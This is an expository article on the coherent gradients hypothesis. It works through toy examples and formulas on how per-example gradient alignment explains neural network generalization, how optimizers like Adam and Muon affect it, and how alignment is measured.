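# Coherent gradients: do examples of one category push a neural network's weights in a shared direction?

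## What is the coherent gradients hypothesis, and what puzzle was it meant to solve?

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed the coherent gradients hypothesis to explain why neural networks usually work on data outside their training set. According to the hypothesis, reducing the error on each training example requires its own change to the network, and similar examples require similar changes. Training follows the average of these changes, so it mostly makes the ones that reduce the error on many examples together.

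### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine the output for each input. The small digit-reading network in 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* has 13,002 weights, counting the offsets called biases. Training starts from random weights and improves them.

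The loss measures how far the network's output for one example is from the correct answer. In the digit-reading network, it is the sum of the squared differences between the ten outputs and their target values. The training loss is the average loss over all training examples, and the goal of training is to reduce it.

For a given example, each weight in a neural network has a slope, which is how fast the loss on that example would rise or fall if the weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the per-example gradient. It is a vector, an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights. The gradient points towards higher loss, so a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction.

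Gradient descent averages the per-example gradients and moves the weights a little way against the average, as Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in *What is backpropagation really doing?*, explain for the same digit network. With $m$ examples, gradients $g_1, \dots, g_m$ and a small number $\eta$, the learning rate, that sets the size of the step, the rule is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_m}{m}$$

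The update direction, in which the weights move, is therefore the average gradient with its sign reversed. In practice, each step usually uses a random batch of perhaps a hundred examples, because going through the whole training set every time would take too long. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent.

Two gradients can be compared by their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In a network with only two weights, if example *a* has the gradient (3, 1) and example *b* has (2, −1), the dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. A small step against *a*'s gradient, with learning rate η, changes the loss on *b* by roughly −η times the dot product. With η = 0.01, the loss on *b* falls by about 0.05 and the loss on *a* by about 0.10. A third example with the gradient (−1, 3) has a dot product of zero with *a*, so the same step leaves its loss about where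 it was. If the dot product were negative, the step would increase the other example's loss.

Two long gradients can have a large dot product even when they point in rather different directions. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors removes this effect. The result is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For *a* and *b* it is about 0.71. Alignment is the degree to which two gradients point the same way, measured by either the dot product or the cosine.

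### The random-label puzzle

The generalization gap is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on unseen examples, and a network generalizes when this gap is small. The classical explanation for a small gap is limited capacity, where capacity is the range of different datasets a type of model can fit. A model with little capacity cannot fit arbitrary data, so if it fits the training set, it has probably found a real pattern. Modern networks have far more weights than training examples, which already made this explanation look doubtful.

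In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced all the training labels with random ones. They then trained standard networks on this data without changing the settings. Because the pictures now carried no information about their labels, a network could fit the labels only by memorization, which means fitting examples one by one in a way that does not help on unseen ones. The accuracies below, in percent, come from runs without explicit regularization (techniques added to discourage overfitting).

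| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Guessing would give 10 percent. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network still reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels without being retuned for them.

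The experiment is awkward for the classical account because the two runs differed only in their labels. The architecture, number of weights, optimizer and optimizer settings were the same, yet one Inception network scores 85.75 percent on unseen images and the other scores 9.78 percent. Any quantity that depends only on the architecture has the same value for both networks, so it cannot explain the difference.

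*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why it does not help to suppose that gradient descent reaches only a small and simple subset of the many functions the network could represent. If that subset were simple, training error would have to be close to test error. With random labels, test error is bound to be high, so training error should also have been high, but it was practically zero.

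Regularization does not explain most of the generalization either. Inception scored 89.05 percent on the correctly labeled test set when trained with random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75 percent without them. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on datasets with only some of the labels scrambled. The networks fitted all of these datasets perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of bad labels. A single training run can evidently learn the real pattern from the good labels and memorize the bad ones.

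None of this refutes the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that low capacity is the condition for a guarantee that holds for any data, and a model without that guarantee may still do well on particular data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes only that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak. The explanation therefore has to include the data, and presumably how training responds to them. Chatterjee asked how gradient descent finds a function that generalizes among all those that fit a real dataset. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), Chatterjee and Zielinski also asked which property of a dataset controls the size of the gap.

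### The comparison with decision trees

Chatterjee started from the observation that decision trees also have this double ability, and nobody finds it mysterious there.

A decision tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no tests on their features, such as whether a certain pixel is darker than some threshold. The training algorithm keeps splitting the training set into groups until all the examples in each group, or leaf, have the same label. If many examples share a pattern, a few tests can separate them from the rest and put them in one leaf, but if there is no pattern, the splitting continues until single examples have their own leaves. Training accuracy is perfect either way, but a leaf built around one example is of little use for classifying new ones.

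*Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting* (Chatterjee and Mishchenko, 2019) had measured this. It trained two forests of ten decision trees each on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, one with the true labels and one with shuffled labels. Both forests fitted their training data perfectly. On unseen digits, the forest trained on true labels reached 95.58 percent accuracy, while the one trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. The trees for the true labels had about 14,000 nodes each, and those for the shuffled labels about 70,000. Roughly half the nodes in a tree of two-way splits are leaves, so each leaf held an average of eight or nine digits with the true labels and fewer than two with the shuffled labels.

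Chatterjee suggested that gradient descent similarly uses common patterns where the data contain them and otherwise fits the examples case by case. The splitting rule explains this behavior in decision trees, but neural networks have no such rule, so the suggestion needs a different mechanism.

The analogy has limits. Chatterjee and Mishchenko also translated trained networks into circuits of logic gates and looked for signals that took a certain value on just one training example, as a lookup table's signals would. In a network trained on shuffled labels, 54,094 of the 60,000 digits triggered no such signal, so even this network mostly did not store each example separately. Chatterjee listed this among the observations that the new hypothesis should eventually explain. "Case by case" is therefore better read as describing the changes that training makes to the weights, since a change can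 serve only one example and still be spread over weights that all the examples use.

### The hypothesis in four steps

In gradient descent the training examples meet in only one place, the sum or average of their gradients. If training detects what examples have in common, Chatterjee reasoned, it must do so there. The hypothesis runs as follows:

1. Similar examples, or similar parts of examples, have similar gradients or gradient components, and dissimilar examples have dissimilar ones.
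2. The overall gradient is the sum of the per-example gradients, so it is stronger in directions where these agree and weaker where they do not.
3. The weights change in proportion to the overall gradient, so they move faster along its strong directions.
4. Training therefore favours changes that lower the loss on many examples at once over changes that lower it for a few or for one.

The first step is a claim about real networks and data, and it could be false, because training on two photographs of cats could change quite different weights. The second and third steps are simple arithmetic. The fourth follows from the others for a single small weight update, which is why Chatterjee's abstract says "locally". Explaining good performance on unseen data takes a further argument, for which Chatterjee used algorithmic stability, the idea that a model generalizes if swapping one training example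 for another hardly changes it.

A thought experiment with two examples, *a* and *b*, shows the mechanism at its smallest. Suppose there are two equally good and independent ways to lower the loss on *a*, perhaps through separate parts of the network. The gradient of *a* then consists of two components of equal length at right angles to each other, and likewise for *b*. Suppose further that one of the two ways is the same for both examples. Call this common component $g_{ab}$, and call the idiosyncratic components, which belong to one example each, $g_{a1}$ and $g_{b1}$. The sum is

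$$g = g_a + g_b = (g_{a1} + g_{ab}) + (g_{b1} + g_{ab}) = g_{a1} + 2\,g_{ab} + g_{b1}$$

When the two examples' gradients are added, the common component counts twice and each idiosyncratic component counts once. Averaging would halve all three and leave their proportions unchanged. Neither gradient alone favors the common component, so its advantage comes only from the addition.

An example *c*, not used in training, might have a gradient made up of $g_{ab}$ and a component of its own, at right angles to all the others. If every component has length 1, a step against $g$ lowers the loss on *a* by about 3η, of which 2η comes from the common component. The step also lowers the loss on *c* by about 2η. If the gradients of *a*, *b* and *c* had no component in common, the same kind of step would lower the loss on *a* by about 2η and leave the loss on *c* about the same. Random labels should make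 a dataset more like this second case. The loss depends on the label as well as the picture, so two nearly identical pictures with unrelated labels no longer require the same change to the weights.

Parts of the idea already existed. In 2019 Stanislav Fort and colleagues proposed stiffness, a statistic based on pairs of per-example gradients, and Karthik Sankararaman and colleagues used a similar measure, gradient confusion, to study the speed of training. According to the 2020 paper, Chatterjee added the causal claim that training generalizes because gradients agree.

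### Which examples count as similar

The hypothesis is about similar examples, and *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) still restates it in those terms. It does not mention categories, meaning sets of examples that people would group together. The hypothesis applies to examples of one category if they are similar in the required sense, which they may well be, but that needs its own evidence. A cat seen from behind and a close-up of a cat's face might share very little at some stage of training. Since the first step allows for similar parts, a picture of a red truck could also share one component with other trucks and another with other red things.

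Which examples count as similar also changes as the weights change. At the start of training, when the weights are random, similarity depends mostly on the raw input and has little to do with the task. Chatterjee gives the example of two images that differ only in the brightness of a few pixels. An untrained network treats these as similar, but it doesn't do the same for an image and a shifted copy of it, even though a person would plainly see the same thing in both. During training, similarity comes to fit the task, as early changes to the weights alter which gradients agree later.

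Shengchao Liu and colleagues showed in 2019 that specially constructed starting weights can lead a network to fit its training data but generalize badly. Chatterjee tentatively suggests that such weights make the network treat examples with similar meanings as different from the start, so it keeps fitting them separately. Because the pictures themselves don't change, a measure of similarity computed from them alone would miss this effect.

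This flexibility makes the hypothesis harder to test. If "similar" means "having similar gradients at this moment", the first step is true by definition and explains nothing. A real test needs some way to judge similarity without relying on the gradients, and Chatterjee conceded that direct verification is hard for this reason. The 2020 experiments instead changed the data and the training rule, using fully connected networks and MNIST. The change to the data was to add wrong labels, which very probably makes the examples in a clean dataset less alike, whatever notion of similarity applies at that point in training.

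## How do shared directions add up while individual ones fade?

In the two-example sum, the common component counts twice and each idiosyncratic component once, but that describes a single step. Chatterjee and Zielinski followed the same arithmetic through a whole training run, using a model small enough to solve by hand. It has six weights and no hidden layer. Its prediction is the sum of the input features, each multiplied by its weight:

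$$\text{prediction} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_6x_6$$

The loss is half the squared difference between prediction and target. Two datasets, L ("real") and M ("random"), each have four training examples and one test example.

| Example | Input in L | Input in M | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
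| 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 5 (held out) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0) | −1 |

Each of the first five features is nonzero in only one example, so it doesn't help predict the others. The sixth feature equals the target in every example of L and is zero in every example of M. The weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) fit the training examples of both datasets perfectly and predict 0 for the held-out one. Memorization alone could therefore have brought the training loss on L to zero.

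### A training run worked out by hand

All weights start at zero. Let $r$ be the fraction of the target that the model has not yet fitted. It starts at 1 and, because the examples are symmetrical, stays equal for all four. The per-example gradients on L are

$$\begin{aligned} g_1 &= -r\,(1,0,0,0,0,1) \\ g_2 &= -r\,(0,1,0,0,0,1) \\ g_3 &= -r\,(0,0,1,0,0,1) \\ g_4 &= -r\,(0,0,0,1,0,1) \end{aligned}$$

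The negative examples look just like the positive ones here, since their inputs and targets are both negative and the signs multiply out. The average is

$$g = -r\left(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,0,1\right)$$

All four gradients have the same sixth entry, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Each of the first four entries comes from a single example, so averaging divides it by four. A step against this average moves the common weight four times as far as any idiosyncratic weight.

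The factor $r$ scales the whole vector, so throughout training the common weight is $4s$ when each idiosyncratic weight is $s$. Training stops when $s + 4s = 1$, which gives 0.2 for the idiosyncratic weights and 0.8 for the common one. The fifth weight stays at zero because no training example uses it. The model's prediction for the held-out example is −0.8, which is 0.8 of the target.

On M, the sixth entry of the average gradient is zero. The first four weights rise to 1 and the training loss falls to zero, but the held-out prediction is 0. Training is also slower on M. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step reduces $r$ by 12.5 percent on L and by 2.5 percent on M, so the model's predictions take 35 steps to reach 99 percent of their target values on L and 182 steps on M.

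Support from several examples matters when one is left out of training. Without example 4, the common weight on L ends at 0.75 instead of 0.8, and the model still predicts 0.75 of the target for that example. On M, the model's prediction for example 4 drops from 1 to 0. Adding examples of the same kind to L raises the common weight, which ends at $m/(m+1)$ with $m$ examples, or about 0.99 with a hundred.

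An older explanation gives the same numbers. Gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero, ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. On L that sum is 0.8 for the solution above, 4 for pure memorization and 1 for a model that uses only the common weight. Chatterjee and Zielinski prefer the gradient-based explanation because training a deep network does not always lead to the smallest weights. That is a reasonable argument, but it can't be tested on L, where both explanations give exactly the same result.

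### Small overlaps and many examples

In L, each gradient's common component is as long as its idiosyncratic one, and any two gradients have a cosine of 0.5. Real gradients may overlap much less. Chatterjee expected strong directions, which many examples support, to differ only slightly at any one step from weak directions, which only one or a few examples support.

To see what a small overlap can do, write each gradient as $g_i = c + u_i$, where $c$ is the common component and $u_i$ the idiosyncratic one. Suppose all the $u_i$ have the same length $|u|$ and lie at right angles to $c$ and to each other. Averaging leaves $c$ as it is. By Pythagoras, the sum of $m$ perpendicular vectors of length $|u|$ has length $\sqrt{m}\,|u|$, and dividing by $m$ gives

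$$\left|\frac{u_1 + \dots + u_m}{m}\right| = \frac{|u|}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Suppose $c$ has length 0.1 and $u$ has length 1. Two such gradients have a cosine of 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01, so anyone comparing just those two would probably call them unrelated. But averaging over 100 examples shrinks the unshared part to $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, the same length as the shared part.

A small step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss on each training example by about $\eta(|c|^2 + |u|^2/m)$. It lowers the loss on an unseen example with the same common component but its own idiosyncratic component by about $\eta|c|^2$. The last column below gives the reduction on the unseen example as a fraction of the reduction on a training example.

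| Examples averaged | Length of shared part | Length of unshared part | Benefit to an unseen example, relative to a training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

For L, both components have length 1 and $m$ is 4, so the same fraction is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The full run also ended at 0.8.

In the average gradient for L, the common entry is 1 and each of the four idiosyncratic entries is 1/4, so the common entry is four times as large as any one of them. Together, the idiosyncratic entries form a vector of length 1/2, so the common part is twice as long as the idiosyncratic part. The factor of four describes how fast one weight moves relative to another, and the factor of two describes how much of the whole step goes into directions that each help only one example.

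### Dilution is not cancellation

Averaging cancels opposed gradients but only dilutes perpendicular ones, though people often say that idiosyncratic gradients "cancel". The opposed gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0) average to zero, and no step along that axis can lower the loss on both examples. The perpendicular gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (½, ½). A step against this average lowers the loss on each example, but half as fast as a step against that example's own gradient would. Chatterjee's 2020 wording, that differing gradients "do not add up", fits both cases.

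The distinction matters in long training runs, because the loss keeps sloping down along a diluted direction until the network has fitted the example. On M, averaging cuts each gradient to a quarter of its strength, but the four weights still reach 1.

One wrong label in L produces both effects. Suppose example 4 has the target −1 instead of 1. Three examples now push the common weight up and one pushes it down, so half of its gradient cancels. The first step raises the loss on example 4 because the common weight moves the wrong way for it. But no other example pushes on example 4's idiosyncratic weight, which keeps falling until it reaches −1.4. The common weight ends at 0.4 and the other three idiosyncratic weights at 0.6. The model fits all four labels, including the wrong one, but predicts only 0.4 of the target for the held-out example.

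Real cancellation also occurs in large networks. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 14 million to 472 million weights, whose progress slowed abruptly early in training. They treated each predicted token (a word or piece of a word) as an example and measured how far the changes in loss offset one another. The measure is 0 if the loss moves in the same direction for every token, and 1 if increases and decreases cancel completely. During the slowdown it rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself cuts the overall improvement tenfold. The individual changes also shrank, but this reduced the improvement by a factor of only 1.5.

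Dilution could not produce this pattern when steps are small, because a small step against the average of perpendicular gradients lowers every example's loss. Mircea and colleagues also compared the gradients themselves, weight by weight, and found strong opposition even at the start of training. This second measurement is harder to interpret, because two gradients can cancel in one weight even when a small step against their average helps both examples. For instance, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) cancel in the second weight but are perpendicular.

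### How depth amplifies the difference

In the linear model, the common weight keeps a lead of exactly four to one. A second layer makes the lead grow. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced each weight with a product of two, $u_j w_j$, and trained this deeper model on L. It can represent the same functions as before, but its gradients differ. For one example,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_j} = -(\text{target} - \text{prediction})\,x_j\,w_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = -(\text{target} - \text{prediction})\,x_j\,u_j$$

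Each weight's gradient is proportional to the matching weight in the other layer, so when $w_6$ grows, $u_6$ gets a larger gradient, and vice versa. All twelve weights start at 0.01 because if they started at zero, every gradient would be zero and training could not begin. By symmetry, $u_j$ and $w_j$ stay equal during training.

The weights grow like compound interest, by a percentage of their current size at each step. At first, with a learning rate of 0.1, the common weights grow by about 10 percent a step and the idiosyncratic ones by about 2.5 percent. In the limit of small steps, the common weight's growth factor is the fourth power of an idiosyncratic weight's, so by the time an idiosyncratic weight has doubled, the common weight has grown sixteenfold.

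| Common weight $w_6$ | Idiosyncratic weight $w_1$ | Average gradient of $w_6$ relative to $w_1$ | m-coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (start) | 0.010 | 4 | 2.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 6.7 | 3.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.018 | 22 | 3.91 |
| 1.00 (near the end) | 0.032 | 126 | 4.00 |

The last column, m-coherence, is the number of examples that an average example helps at one step, counting itself. In the linear model it stays at 2.5, because each example helps itself fully and the three others by half. In the deeper model it rises towards its maximum of 4 as the common weights begin to supply nearly all of the gradient. Most of the rise happens very early. When $w_6$ is 0.10, it contributes only 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent of the target, to the prediction, but m-coherence is already 3.91.

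Near the end, the common feature supplies about 99.9 percent of the prediction and an example's own feature about 0.1 percent, so the held-out prediction rises from 80 percent of the target to about 99.9 percent. This is partly because the weights start small. If they had all started at 0.1, their growth would have compounded less, and the example's own feature would have kept about 3 percent.

A known growth law extends the pattern to more layers. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, restate it from work by Saxe and colleagues in 2014. Let $\theta$ be the strength with which a linear network of $k$ layers uses one direction in the data, and let $\lambda$ be the strength that the data call for. Then

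$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = k\,\theta^{\,2-2/k}\,(\lambda - \theta)$$

With one layer the exponent is 0, so being stronger does not make a direction grow faster. With two layers the exponent is 1, and it approaches 2 as layers are added, which increases the advantage of directions that are stronger early on. The law holds for linear networks under simplifying conditions, including uncorrelated inputs of equal spread and layers that start in balance. It makes amplification plausible for ordinary deep networks but does not prove it.

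Depth can also favor one hidden unit over another. In another example by Chatterjee and Zielinski, one hidden unit receives the common feature and a second receives only idiosyncratic ones. When all weights start at 0.01, the first unit's output weight grows much faster than the second's. It still overtakes the second's when that weight starts at 0.1 or 0.2. But if the second unit's output weight starts large enough, it stays larger and the network generalizes poorly.

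### Small batches

The arithmetic so far averages over the whole training set. If each step uses a single example, the step contains both $c$ and $u_i$ in full. On L, the first step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves example 1's own weight and the common weight to 0.1 each. Over the following steps, the common weight grows larger than the idiosyncratic weights because every example moves it, while only one example moves each of the others. After one pass through the four examples, the common weight is 0.34 and the idiosyncratic weights are between 0.07 and 0.10. Chatterjee also noted in a footnote that with small batches, the bias towards shared directions has to be considered over time.

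The linear model ends with the same weights whatever the batch size. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) explain why in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. Each gradient is a multiple of an example's input, so weights that start at zero always remain a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one set of weights of this form fits all four examples in L, the one with values 0.2 and 0.8. Networks with hidden layers have no such guarantee, but Chatterjee and Zielinski cite experiments in which full-batch training also generalizes well, so random batches are evidently not essential for generalization.

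### Adam and Muon

The third step of the hypothesis depends on weights moving in proportion to the gradient. They don't under Adam, long the default optimizer for many networks. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient.

On L with the full batch, this erases the common weight's advantage. A lemma by Wilson and colleagues applies exactly, so the five weights in use move together and all end at 0.5, and the held-out prediction is half the target. More data of the same kind would not help, because the common weight would still end at 0.5 with a hundred examples.

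Batch size made no difference to the linear model's final weights under plain gradient descent, but it matters for Adam. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with one example per step. When Adam's memory of past gradients is long, one pass through the data moves each weight by roughly its average gradient divided by the square root of the sum of its squared per-example gradients. On L, the common weight has an average gradient of $r$ and a divisor of $2r$, while an idiosyncratic weight has $r/4$ and $r$, so the common weight moves twice as far. This is only an analogy, because the result concerns classification data in which no feature is zero.

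| Training rule on L | Movement of common weight relative to an idiosyncratic one | Held-out prediction, 4 training examples | Held-out prediction, 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Adam, one example per step (by analogy) | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Adam, full batch | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a sharper contrast for a two-layer convolutional network. Each artificial image has one patch containing a feature shared across the dataset and another containing noise unique to that image. Both large-batch and small-batch Adam reach zero training error, but on new images the large-batch version does no better than guessing, while the small-batch version makes almost no mistakes. The shared feature is present in every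 batch, whereas each image's noise appears in only one batch per pass through the data. Between appearances, the noise's contribution to Adam's running averages fades, and weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, shrinks its effect on the weights.

Tang and colleagues found that the test error of two standard networks on CIFAR-10 rose sharply once the batch size passed a threshold. They also concede that some modern vision networks do well with large batches, which contradicts the theory's prediction.

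A newer optimizer, Muon, goes further in leveling strong and weak directions. It breaks each weight matrix's update into perpendicular components and gives them all the same strength. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) list DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, they tested a simplified version on a task with a hidden common structure. Seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and the network had to map each number to a fixed vector through one of seven output channels. Every route from a source to a channel ran through one shared layer, but training covered only two channels per source. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent and simplified Muon both fitted the trained routes perfectly, but only stochastic gradient descent also produced the right answers on the untrained ones.

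Noise from small batches can partly undo the leveling. In the simplest case, an optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient, so gradients of 0.4 and 0.1 produce equal steps. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added before the sign is taken, the steps average 0.31 and 0.08, close to the original ratio. Jacobs and Burkholz derived this effect for a model of Muon without momentum (a running average of past gradients) and found that it restores the tendency to learn strong directions first, more strongly in deeper networks. How far this result carries over is uncertain, because the simplified Muon that missed the common structure also used batches, and Baek and colleagues proved that a sign-based optimizer with enough momentum behaves the same at every batch size.

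Favoring strong directions does not always help. Dragutinović and colleagues added to each handwritten digit a single bright pixel whose position revealed the label, and tested the networks on digits without the pixel. Both the digit's shape and the pixel are features that many training examples share. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon. When the pixel was bright enough to become the stronger direction, Muon did better because it had been learning the shape at the same time.

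## How is alignment measured, and what does each measure miss?

In the toy datasets L and M, the common component is visible in the table of inputs. In a real network nobody knows it in advance, so researchers compute the gradients of a sample of examples and summarize them in one or a few numbers, almost all of which are based on the dot product of two gradients.

### From the loss to the dot product

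A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point by its value and its slopes there. If the weights move from $w$ by a small step $h$, the loss on example *b* becomes

$$\ell_b(w+h) \approx \ell_b(w) + g_b \cdot h$$

because each weight changes the loss by its slope times the distance it moves, and the dot product adds up these changes. A step for example *a* alone is $h = -\eta g_a$, so

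$$\ell_b(w-\eta g_a) - \ell_b(w) \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

A step for *a* changes the loss on *a* itself by $-\eta|g_a|^2$. Since the order of a dot product doesn't matter, a step for *b* with the same learning rate changes the loss on *a* by as much as a step for *a* changes the loss on *b*.

The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step. At the start of training on L, the gradients of examples 1 and 2 have a dot product of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted drop in the loss on example 2 after a step for example 1 is 0.1, and the actual drop is 0.095. With a learning rate of 2, the predicted drop is 2, but the step overshoots and the loss stays at 0.5.

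A full-batch step lowers the average loss by about $\eta|g|^2$, where $g$ is the average gradient. Multiplying out gives

$$|g|^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} g_i \cdot g_j$$

This is the average dot product over all pairs, including each example paired with itself. It has no fixed scale, since multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the average by 100. The measures in use differ mainly in how they remove the scale and which pairs they include.

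### Stiffness

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, average over pairs of different examples in two ways:

$$S_{\text{sign}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(g_1\cdot g_2)\right], \qquad S_{\cos} = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(g_1, g_2)\right]$$

Sign stiffness is the share of pairs of examples that help each other minus the share that harm each other. A value of 0.5 could mean 75 percent helpful pairs and 25 percent harmful ones. Sign stiffness doesn't measure how much the examples help each other. For example, the gradients from the previous section have a common component of length 0.1 and perpendicular idiosyncratic components of length 1. Every pair is slightly helpful, so sign stiffness is 1, while cosine stiffness is 0.01.

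The class stiffness matrix sorts the pairs by label. Its entry for classes *A* and *B* is the average stiffness over pairs with one example from each:

$$C(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_{X_1\in A,\; X_2\in B,\; X_1\neq X_2}\left[S(X_1,X_2)\right]$$

For ten classes this is a ten-by-ten table. The diagonal shows whether a training step on one cat helps with other cats, and the remaining entries show whether it helps with trucks or horses. Fort and colleagues found the sign version clearer for relations between classes and the cosine version more useful within a class. They also varied which datasets the pairs came from. Pairing a training example with a held-out one tests generalization most directly, because it measures how much learning from the training data helps on held-out data.

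### Alpha and m-coherence

Chatterjee and Zielinski remove the scale by comparing the real step with an imaginary one. Suppose every example could have a private copy of the weights and take a step against its own gradient. The average loss would then fall by η times the average squared length of the per-example gradients. Alpha is the real reduction divided by this ideal one:

$$\alpha = \frac{|g|^2}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i |g_i|^2}$$

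Alpha is 1 only if all gradients are identical, 0 only if they average to zero, and $1/m$ for $m$ perpendicular gradients. Multiplying alpha by $m$ gives m-coherence, which is 1 for perpendicular gradients and $m$ for identical ones.

At the start of training on L, each example's gradient has a squared length of 1 + 1 = 2. The average gradient has entries of ¼ in four places and 1 in the sixth place, so its squared length is 4 × 1/16 + 1 = 5/4. Alpha is 5/4 divided by 2, or 5/8, and m-coherence is 4 × 5/8 = 2.5.

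When all gradients have the same length, alpha is closely tied to the average cosine over different examples:

$$m\alpha = 1 + (m-1)\times \text{average cosine}$$

For L this gives 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 again. The formula also shows that m-coherence can be high even when the gradients overlap very little. In a sample of 50,000 gradients of equal length, an m-coherence of 20 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.0004.

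Quite different datasets can have the same m-coherence. If the 50,000 gradients form 2,500 groups of 20 identical ones, with the groups at right angles to each other, m-coherence is 20. It can also be 20 if all 50,000 share one very weak component. "Each example helps 20 examples" is literally true in the first dataset, but in the second each example helps every other one slightly. Anyone looking for categories needs a breakdown by group, such as the class stiffness matrix, to tell these cases apart.

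Alpha takes little computation. It requires only a running sum of the gradients and a running sum of their squared lengths, so the work grows in proportion to the sample. Comparing all pairs among 50,000 examples would take 1.25 billion dot products. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, a 2023 paper on language models with over a billion weights, gave up on comparing all pairs because even a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold only a few gradients.

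Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, use the same shortcut for pairs of different examples:

$$\sum_{i\neq j} g_i\cdot g_j = \Big|\sum_i g_i\Big|^2 - \sum_i |g_i|^2$$

Computing the average cosine stiffness doesn't require comparing every pair, although both they and Chatterjee and Zielinski list cosine stiffness among the measures that do. The identity also applies to the average cosine once each gradient is scaled to length 1, but there is no such shortcut for sign stiffness.

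### Diversity, signal-to-noise ratio and confusion

Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*, wanted to know how large a mini-batch can be before adding examples stops saving training steps. Their measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i |g_i|^2}{\left|\sum_i g_i\right|^2}$$

By this formula, gradient diversity is 1 divided by m-coherence. (Chatterjee and Zielinski call it the reciprocal of alpha, which is off by a factor of $m$.) Gradient diversity is $1/m$ for identical gradients and 1 for perpendicular ones. As *GIFT* (2026) notes, it exceeds 1 exactly when the dot products between different examples add up to less than zero. The suggested limit on batch size is proportional to $m\Delta$, or 1/alpha. When gradients are nearly identical, a second example in the batch adds little to the first.

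The gradient signal-to-noise ratio, or GSNR, applies to one weight at a time. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, divide the squared mean of a weight's gradient by its variance across examples. If $r_j$ is the GSNR of weight $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its alpha over the same examples, then

$$\alpha_j = \frac{r_j}{1+r_j}$$

For an idiosyncratic weight in L, one example has a gradient of size 1 and the other three have a gradient of 0. The mean is 1/4 and the variance is 3/16, so the GSNR is 1/3 and alpha is 1/4. For the common weight, the variance is zero, so the GSNR is infinite and alpha is 1.

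Liu and colleagues also derived what GSNR implies for unseen data. They define the one-step generalization ratio as the expected drop in test loss divided by the expected drop in training loss. For small steps and $n$ training examples it is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j W_j\,\frac{1}{r_j + 1/n}$$

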